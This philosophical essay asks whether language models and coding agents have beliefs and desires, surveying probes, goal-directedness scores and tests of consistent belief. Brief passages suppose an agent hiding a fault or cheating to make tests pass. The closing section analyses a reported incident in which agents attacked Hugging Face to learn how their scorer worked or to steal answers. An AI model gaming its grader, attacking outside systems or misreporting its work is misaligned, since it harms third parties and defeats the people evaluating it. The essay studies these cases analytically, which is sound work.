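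A new name is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, which didn't use the name for him. Lederman and Mahowald also imagine a model drawing a picture out of keyboard characters and naming its parts, so that even the things named are new. They think models of that generation could easily do this.

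On the usual theory, somebody introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald look for a person who could have supplied the intention:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might have done so, but models without this training could probably invent names too.
- The model's creators might have built it for something else, such as measuring how probable sentences are.
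- The user might have intended the name to refer, but a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- The reader might supply the meaning. But if a frog's croak before rain happened to sound like "rain", a reader of the weather could learn from it, and the frog still wouldn't be using a word.

If the model itself has intentions, the problem disappears, so they count the new names as some evidence that it does.

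The evidence isn't strong. The guests in Lewis's detective story understood X, Y and Z as names for whoever did what the detective described. We can treat "Marion Starlight" in the same way, and the words in the description could all have inherited their meanings from human writers. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that the detective intended his letters to work like this, whereas a library has no intentions. But then much depends on whether the name would refer to Robespierre even if the prompt were random, and intuitions about that are shaky. Lederman and Mahowald also admit some sympathy for the reply that the new names don't refer to anything.

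Coding agents may provide better examples. The agent repairing the website might write a new function, name it, and use that name correctly in a dozen files, where any mistake would make the program fail.

Interpretationists hold that something can have beliefs without being intelligent and without anything inside it corresponding to a particular belief. Lederman and Mahowald mention that on many views, including this one, spiders and fish have beliefs. A believer's behavior also doesn't all have to make sense. We explain people's shivers and slips of the tongue by biology rather than by beliefs and desires, and a model's made-up facts may similarly need a different explanation. But even a made-up fact can fit a pattern. If a model invents the claim that a certain professor teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will also place her office in Cambridge. An interpretationist would say that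 a model had no beliefs only if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent.

### Goals that come from a prompt

The agent looks like a good candidate for having beliefs and desires by the standard of simplicity. The programmer can anticipate hundreds of its commands from one sentence about its goal and a few about the website, though she could never calculate them from the weights. But Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action weaker than the evidence about representation.

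Goldstein and Levinstein's older evidence comes from games. In a 2024 study, Mei and colleagues had two early versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The older version offered more after playing the responder, and the newer one asked for less as responder after playing the proposer. Coding agents are much better evidence, since they break a task into parts, test their work over many steps and change their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is still open.

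They worry that such an agent's goals come from the user, but this seems the least serious of their doubts. Dennett's chess computer got its goal from its programmers, and a decorator can want to finish your kitchen because you asked her to.

They also say that current agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones and so never build a lasting set of beliefs. That depends on the design, because an agent that saves notes can read them in later sessions. In any case, a man who remembers nothing of yesterday can still believe that there is a cup in front of him.

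Their point that several sources shape the agent's behaviour at once is harder to dismiss. These sources include the original training on text, later training that rewards helpful answers, the operator's standing instructions and the user's request, and they have no clear order of priority. Raphaël Millière argued in 2025 that the later training produces only shallow tendencies, which vary with the prompt. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues noted in 2023 that slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

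Sensitivity to the wording of a prompt is a serious problem because it makes the interpretation less compact. Suppose the agent repairs the fault if the programmer writes "fix the double charges" but hides it if she writes "make the tests pass by five o'clock". We would then have to add a clause for each wording, much as we needed a separate barometer rule for each thing the commuter did. Shanahan's observation concerns models from 2023 or earlier, so it doesn't show how consistent current agents are. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest measuring consistency by varying the prompts.

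### Explaining the behaviour away

Deflationists hold that ascribing mental states to language models is always a mistake. Many argue that a model merely predicts the next word (or piece of a word) from patterns in human text, so beliefs add nothing to the explanation of what it writes. Morgan similarly explained how his terrier opened the gate without supposing that the dog understood latches.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this argument the "redescription fallacy". Developers train a model to predict text, but it doesn't follow that predicting text is all the trained model can do. A model might learn to do arithmetic, for example, because that helps it predict what comes after "2 + 2 =". The argument also leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

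Grzankowski and colleagues add that another explanation can make beliefs unnecessary only if it competes with the explanation that cites beliefs and is better. We can explain a woman's movements by her nerve cells, but most people don't conclude that her beliefs had nothing to do with how she moved. The explanation that a model is "only multiplying matrices" is true whatever the model writes, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will write next.

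Some arguments of this kind work. As Chalmers and others have recognised, a model trained on many descriptions of human feelings could write "I am in pain" without feeling anything. The training text contains reports like this one, so it explains this one completely. But the training text doesn't include the fact that this website's fault isn't in its payment module. Training may explain how the agent became able to work that out, but it can't replace an explanation that mentions what the agent found in the code.

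Other deflationists say a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When an islander describes a new catapult, the octopus has no idea what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause text about cats, and that a clever enough reader could form hypotheses about what produced the text. The objection is also weaker against an agent that can run the website, see a customer pay twice, and try again after a repair.

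The remaining deflationary argument is that a model's successes are fragile. If a pupil gets sums right only on the tutor's own tests, the tutor will suspect that the pupil has memorised the answers. Language models have failed in a similar way on a well-known riddle, in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon due to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". Models correctly answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, but some gave the same answer when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Their comparison shows that a few such mistakes don't prove that a model can't reason, though frequent mistakes across a whole subject would be stronger evidence. Freire and colleagues cite evidence that models become less accurate in long conversations,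 which is a reason to check the agent's work more carefully in the fifth hour than in the first.

After answering these arguments, Grzankowski and colleagues propose that our habit of ascribing mental states gives us some reason to think language models have them, though later evidence can overturn it. They limit this to states that require little, such as knowledge, belief and desire, and are more cautious about conscious experience. If you had exchanged letters with someone all your life, you wouldn't need to see her to know she had a mind, and they think it would be chauvinistic to apply a different standard to a machine just because it is a machine.

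The comparison leaves out why letters used to be such good evidence, which is that until recently only people could write them. A machine trained on millions of letters may write good ones for a different reason. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing understanding in text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Users attributed understanding to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, and a more fluent program could make that illusion stronger. So the presumption in favour of belief is weak for a chatbot that has only talked pleasantly, and stronger for an agent that has found and repaired a website fault nobody had described to it. The agent could not have made the repair through pleasant talk alone.

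### Who the believer would be

Shevlin, who also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, divides the field into three frameworks. On the "mindless machines" view, ascribing mental states to language models is both false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, it is false but useful, like talk about fictional characters. On the view he develops, models are "minimal cognitive agents" that have something like beliefs and desires, to a limited degree. He argues that "belief", unlike some other mental terms, is a "shallow" concept, meaning that whether a system has beliefs doesn't depend much on how it works inside. Psychofunctionalists deny that belief is shallow in this sense.

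Shanahan and his colleagues proposed in 2023 that we describe chatbots as playing roles. When a chatbot writes that it is excited to help, we can say that it is playing a helpful character. Shevlin objects that role play normally requires an underlying agent who plays the role. He also thinks that users can't easily keep up the pretence with systems designed to seem human. Role play may explain why a chatbot says it is excited, but it doesn't explain how an agent that plays a competent programmer succeeds in repairing a website, since playing a pilot doesn't enable an actor to land a plane.

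It is not obvious what, if anything, believed that the fault was in the payment module. The model is a poor candidate, because the same weights may be running thousands of other sessions at that moment, none of which concerns this website. We could credit the model with more general beliefs, for example about the programming language, since that information is in the weights and affects every session.

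The single session is a better candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. One session might want to beat you at chess and another to write a good poem. This also weakens the objection about instability, because two agents may behave differently without either being inconsistent. But sessions are odd individuals. If the programmer copies the session in the third hour and lets both copies continue, one believer becomes two. If the conversation grows too long and a fresh session takes over with only the notes, it is unclear whether the same believer continues.

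Some beliefs and desires are rightly attributed to the character. Suppose the programmer asks the agent to draft a complaint from an imaginary customer who thinks the company is stealing from him. The customer believes in the theft, but we don't expect the agent to call the police. The agent will keep looking for a fault in the code, so the belief about the fault belongs to the session, not to the customer.

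Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains everything a model writes. If so, the model itself would have beliefs, and its conflicting statements would be lies. To test this, we would need to say in advance what would please a particular user. Otherwise the goal would fit anything the model wrote.

### What the ascription is for

The programmer needs to know what the agent will do next and whether to check its work, so she can ascribe beliefs to the session and drop any ascription that predicts badly. A colleague choosing a model for the whole company cares about tendencies that recur across sessions, so he should ask about the model rather than any one session.

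The choice matters more if the agent could have a welfare. Many philosophers think that someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if this is right and language agents have desires, then things can go well or badly for them, even if they aren't conscious. But the concept of desire that helps the programmer may be too weak to support this conclusion. Chris Heathwood, whom they cite, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from finding it genuinely attractive, and thinks that only attraction matters for welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as attracted to what it pursues by reasoning from its basic goals. Someone could agree that the agent plans this way and still doubt that this makes its failures bad for it.

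Freire and colleagues warn that people who confide in chatbots may treat a system as a friend or a trusted expert before anyone knows whether it has the abilities they credit it with. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but gets them from human designers and users. The term would remind a lonely user that the system may not care about him. It would be less helpful to the programmer, who already knows where the goal came from and wants to know what the agent now thinks is wrong with the website.

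| Standard | Deciding question | Likely verdict on the agent | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday psychology | Do its states do most of what people expect beliefs and desires to do? | Yes, for the task in hand | What it writes may not match what it does, and surveys haven't shown how people use "believe" of machines |
| Scientific psychology | Which laws define belief, and does it obey them? | No by detailed human laws, undecided by general ones | Much of the evidence about inner states comes from small or older models |
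| Simplicity | Do a few beliefs and goals predict its work better than any rival description? | Yes within one session, less clearly across sessions | A change of wording may change its apparent goal |
| Usefulness | What does the person who ascribes the belief need to know or decide? | Yes for supervising its work, undecided for its welfare | Different purposes require different concepts, and perhaps different believers |

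## How tests for beliefs and goals in AI systems depend on the standard

The programmer whose agent is repairing the booking website could test what it wants in three ways. She could check whether a goal predicts its commands better than a mechanical rule would, look for the goal in the model's internal activity, or offer the agent a series of choices and see whether it chooses consistently. Researchers have tried all three methods on AI systems. Each relies on a different account of what a belief or a goal is, so a system may pass one test and fail another even if nobody has made a mistake.

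### Agent or device?

Interpretationists ask whether we can predict a system better by treating it as a goal-seeker. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this question into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. An observer treats a system as a "device" if she describes it by a rule for responding to each input, and as an "agent" if she describes it by what it is trying to achieve. She can often do both, as with Dennett's chess computer.

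The observer begins by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. She then works out how probable each of them makes the behaviour she has seen. Suppose the answer is 0.02 for the agent description and 0.005 for the device description. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability that the system is an agent is:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8

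Both numbers are small because any exact sequence of moves is improbable. Only their ratio matters.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had it heading for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. In the device descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in the square ahead, which still allows more than a hundred trillion different rules. Their results imply roughly these odds:

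| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random | Device | About 12 to 1 |

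The last row shows that the method only compares the two kinds of description. Neither predicted the random moves well, but the device descriptions did slightly better, so the method gave the triangle a 92% probability of being a device.

The result also depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In another trial the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. The device descriptions predicted this better than any agent description with a single goal, but much worse than agent descriptions that Orseau and colleagues allowed to change goal. The device descriptions were also at a disadvantage because none of them could respond to a balloon on the far side of the grid, whereas the agent descriptions used a complete map. A description of a homing device that turned towards anything magenta might have predicted the direct route just as well.

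If the observer considers every possible computer program, she has the opposite problem. Some programs work out the best route to a goal and then follow it, so she can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, or taking the observer's own knowledge and computing power into account. They call the resulting probability subjective. This subjectivity doesn't matter to the programmer, who wants to know which description to use, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks that whether the agent has goals doesn't depend on who is watching.

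### How much of the behaviour a goal predicts

The programmer may already have a goal in mind and want to know how well it accounts for what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They first give each outcome a utility according to how well it meets the goal. They then find the most random pattern of choices that would achieve the goal as well as the system does. Using the most random pattern avoids assuming anything about the system except how successful it is. The score is how much better this pattern predicts the system's choices than chance does.

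Suppose the agent has four possible actions, one of which helps to stop the double charges and three of which are equally useless. It takes the helpful action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The most random pattern with that success rate is exactly what the agent does, so the score in bits is:

log₂ 4 + 0.85 log₂ 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 1.15

An agent that chose at random would score 0 bits, and one that always took the helpful action would score 2. Scores add up over decisions, so twenty like this one would give about 23 bits out of a possible 40.

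Suppose that the agent still succeeds 85% of the time but makes the same mistake whenever it fails. Its choices are easier to predict than before, but it still scores 1.15, because the goal doesn't explain why it prefers one useless action to the other two. The score measures only how well this goal predicts the agent's choices, which an observer might predict better by other means. It also doesn't distinguish succeeding on purpose from failing on purpose. A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it, though MacDermott and colleagues say that one could give the first mouse's score a minus sign.

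Researchers tested the score in a small simulated world with a cliff along one edge. As they made a successful program act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the target, although the program was still doing as well as possible. This is reasonable, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. If she measures only the system's own actions, anything that always responds the same way to the same circumstances can get the highest possible score, since she can credit it with wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. A system may also score low because it is pursuing an outcome the researcher didn't think to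 measure.

A high score may not identify the right goal either. If the agent can make the tests pass only by repairing the website, we would predict the same commands whether it wants the tests to pass or wants to stop the double charges. To tell these goals apart, the programmer has to put the agent in a situation where it could pass the tests by cheating. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only in the observed circumstances, and that the score can change if the circumstances do.

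Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or only the protein in it. Another reason is that the calculation becomes unmanageable when agents respond to one another. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one walks away, she may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To find out which, an observer has to work out what she thinks the other mouse will do, which depends on what the other mouse thinks about her.

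These are good reasons to specify the goal and the circumstances when saying how goal-directed a system is. They don't make the measurements arbitrary, because two researchers who agree on the goal, the possible actions and the circumstances should get the same score. In the same way, two surveyors can get different lengths for a coastline if their rulers differ in length, but will agree if they use the same ruler. Interpretationists can accept that the score depends on these choices, since they already allow that more than one interpretation may be good. Representationalists are more likely to conclude that behaviour was the wrong thing to measure.

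### Reading beliefs from a model's activity

A representationalist can look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier for a model's internal activity. Researchers give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activity in one of its layers, and label each recording "true" or "false". They train the probe on the labelled recordings, without the sentences. If it can then sort recordings of new sentences correctly, the model's activity must carry some information that correlates with their truth. David Chalmers calls the wider project of explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire "propositional interpretability".

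A state can carry information without being a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein therefore proposed four requirements in 2024, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise:

- Accuracy: the states should be true in cases where we would expect the system to know the answer.
- Coherence: they should be more or less consistent with one another and add up to a single picture of the world.
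- Uniformity: the system should have states of the same kind across different subjects.
- Use: the states should normally help to produce what the system does.

These requirements leave out human peculiarities such as discomfort at contrary evidence, so psychofunctionalists could apply them to Martians as well as to people. A probe that works well on one set of sentences may provide little evidence that a model meets any of the requirements except accuracy. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early probe on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negative ones. A model that believes Paris is in France should also reject the claim that Paris isn't in France, so what this probe found was too limited to be a general marker of truth.

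Later results were better. Marks and Tegmark found that in large enough models, true and false statements lie in different directions in the space of possible activity. By altering the activity, they could change whether a model treated a statement as true. Bürger and colleagues then found two relevant directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede think it would be strange for a believer to have a direction for truth that it used only some of the time. This objection doesn't seem serious, because people may well process negative sentences differently too, as the card-sorting experiment suggested.

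A more difficult problem is that a probe may detect something that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself. Most of the true sentences on a typical list are also ones that experts accept and many people have written, so a model that tracked only what people generally say might appear to track what is true. The choice of labels also matters. Researchers who probed the Othello model got very different results when they labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

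Researchers can also study a model's beliefs by giving it a new one. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that further training can implant claims that behave much like the model's genuine knowledge. But implanted claims that contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle. A representationalist can say that these claims fail the coherence requirement. A dispositionalist doesn't need to look for a stored claim. If a model repeats what it was trained to say but abandons it in other settings, she can say that the model, like Juliet, is in between believing and not believing.

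### Mistakes about the world and failures to pursue a goal

If an agent fails to reach its apparent goal, it may not have that goal, or it may be wrong about its surroundings. We often make this distinction with people. A woman who carries an umbrella on a sunny day probably misheard the forecast. Arghal, Chen and colleagues used probes to make this distinction for a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to find its way through grids with walls to a target square. The prompt showed the whole grid, and the model chose one step at a time.

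The probes reconstructed a map of the grid from the model's activity before it began to reason about its next step. They identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They were imprecise about the walls, but their best estimates of the target's position and the model's own were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors therefore look like those of an agent that wants to reach the target but has only a rough idea of where things are.

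One result makes it harder to treat these maps as the model's beliefs. If an agent acts on its beliefs, they should predict its actions better than the facts do wherever the two differ. But the model's moves were right on the real grid about 87% of the time and on the reconstructed grid only 82.5% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by reducing a blurred map to a single most probable position for the model and the target. When they allowed for several possible positions, the model's moves were right more often on the maps than on the real grid. Their explanation is reasonable, but allowing up to ten positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

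The evidence that the model uses these maps is weaker still. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity directly, its choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. Altering a single layer at the points in the text where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model may therefore choose its moves using something other than the map that researchers can read. The map also became harder to read after the model had reasoned about its move, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to read. A representationalist would have to explain whether the model's belief about the grid had faded or had only taken a form that the probe couldn't detect.

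The model's behaviour raised a separate question about what it wanted. In grids where it needed a key to open a door, it did almost perfectly. In others the key was useless because there was no door, but the model still picked it up on 17% of its trips, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in a game. An interpretationist could add a weak desire for keys, which would make the description longer but save many corrections. By everyday standards it seems just as natural to say that the key distracted the model, as a shop window may distract someone who only wants to get home. We can't decide which description is better from the percentages alone.

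### Do probes need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think that probes are too fragile to show what a model believes unless researchers begin with its behaviour. Their main argument uses Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and argue consistently from that assumption, without believing it. Acceptances can be true, fit together, cover many subjects and guide action, so they can meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. We normally tell belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, but the barrister stops accepting her client's innocence when the trial ends.

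The website agent might be like the barrister, treating the payment module as faulty only because the programmer asked it to start there. A probe trained on true and false sentences wouldn't show her whether this was so.

Friedman and Duede find a similar problem in work on intentions. In the model that planned its rhymes in advance, a rhyme it hadn't chosen still affected the line it wrote. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that the model was not committed to its choice in the way people are committed to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves them a good backup. If so, the same internal evidence fits both having an intention and lacking one.

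They propose that researchers study what models do in many settings, varying the training, the prompt, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model is given. They compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which adjust their signals to avoid jamming one another. Biologists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching fish catch prey. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

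One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as whether to use disposable cutlery. After the models had debated a question or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede remark that we can report this result without saying that the models have beliefs. A programmer deciding how long to let an agent run can therefore use the result whatever her view of belief. But we can't tell from the experiment what the models believe without an account of what belief is.

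A defender of probes can accept most of this and use probes in varied settings too. The programmer could raise the stakes of a mistake without changing the evidence, then change the evidence without changing the stakes, and take a probe reading each time. If the reading for "the fault is in the payment module" changed only with the evidence, the agent would seem to believe it. If the reading changed with the stakes, the agent would seem merely to accept it. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough for this. They may be right, but their objection applies to present methods rather than to the general approach of examining a system's internal states.

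Behaviour can be just as ambiguous as inner activity. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers have the same measurements but no direct record of whether the sun was shining. One reporter might give its honest opinion, while another might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers' judgements are correct, both give the same answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct.

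This theorem is about training, but it suggests a limit on testing. Testers can tell the two reporters apart by their answers only if they know the answer to a question that the developers would get wrong. Without such a question, they may have to look inside the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about inner tests as well. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that different systems can pursue the same goal in so many ways that they share no inner sign of it. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a goal can be defined by one kind of inner state that all systems with that goal share. It is only weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read the activity of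 a single model while it works.

### Choices, bets and stated probabilities

Decision theorists infer a person's beliefs from her choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single degree of belief can account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

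For each case, a model gave a numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different forms. For example, one prompt was an instruction to recommend a kidney test if the probability of disease was above 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. In a third, the model could take a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which again means p is above 20%.

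Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. For each yes-or-no question, they used this formula:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The values of a and b are fixed for each question, and b is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could fit any behaviour. They estimated z from some of a model's answers to a new case and used it to predict the others.

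This worked well for the most capable models. When Smolin and Wilder predicted the order of two cases, their accuracy was usually between 80% and 95%, where chance would be 50%. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. The predictions remained quite accurate even for a form of question, or an area, that they hadn't used to fit the formula.

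Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision took the form of a bet, and the difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder point out that reluctance to bet may reflect a dislike of risk rather than a mistake. They also think a weaker model may have a degree of belief but convert it differently into each kind of answer. At least for strong models and simple decisions, the results weaken the older objection that language models can't have beliefs because rewording a question changes what they do.

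An interpretationist should take this as good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about such cases. Someone who thinks belief requires an inner representation will reply that z is a number in a statistical model, and that nobody has found it in the language models. Friedman and Duede's worry also applies, since a model could accept a probability for the sake of the exercise and answer all sixteen questions accordingly. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

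They also tested whether beliefs belong to the model or to a single session. They had two models of different capability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Separate sessions therefore tend to share a general view of a case but can reach their own conclusions about it. This gives the programmer a reason to ask the session that did the work what it thinks instead of opening a new one.

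The experiment provides less evidence about desires, because the prompts specified what the models should aim for. To discover what a model wants, researchers have to leave the aim open. They then need some other way to find out what it believes, because a model that declines to recommend a kidney test may think the patient is healthy, or it may care more about avoiding false alarms.

### Judging a motive

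People who investigate incidents often have to make this kind of judgement. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged in August 2026 that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scorer (whatever graded their performance) worked. An obvious rival explanation would be that the agents wanted to steal the correct answers. Either motive could lead an agent to attack the same target, and either kind of information would help it get a better score.

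By the standard of everyday psychology, we would begin with what the agents wrote while working and check whether they acted accordingly. If an agent found the answers, ignored them and kept looking for the scorer, it would be hard to say that it wanted to steal the answers. But what an agent writes about its reasons may be insincere or inaccurate. Friedman and Duede note that models' accounts of how they reached an answer are often misleading. Rajcic and Søgaard add that reading such records by hand is highly subjective, and that it is often unclear how far behaviour in a staged test would carry over to the real world.

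A psychofunctionalist would want to find a state that represented the scorer and show that it guided the attack. Investigators can't do this from written records alone. They would have to run the model again, alter the state and see whether the agents stopped looking for the scorer. Arghal and colleagues had trouble getting clear results of this kind from a small model on a grid of at most 15 by 15 squares, so it is unreasonable to expect them soon for an incident like this one.

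To judge by simplicity, we would compare how well the two motives predict everything the agents did. Small differences on each decision can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each of twenty independent decisions is one and a half times as probable if the agents were curious about the scorer as it is if they wanted the answers. Together, the decisions then favour curiosity by about 3,300 to 1. But if the agents copied one another, the decisions aren't independent, and twenty similar ones may be little better as evidence than one.

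Further experiments would be more convincing than a closer reading of the same records. Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. In a secure simulation, researchers could give the agents a full description of the scorer but keep the answers hidden. If the agents had only wanted to understand the scorer, they should lose interest in breaking in. Researchers could also supply the answers but not the description. If the agents took the answers and kept investigating the scorer, it would be very hard to explain them as thieves.

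How much of this evidence we need depends on why we are asking. A security engineer can protect both the scorer and the answers without knowing which the agents were after. A developer who wants to train the next model differently needs to know which it was, because removing an interest in scorers may not remove a willingness to steal answers. Anyone who accuses the agents of deception also needs evidence about their beliefs, since an agent that gives a false account of what it did is deliberately deceiving someone only if it knows the account is false.
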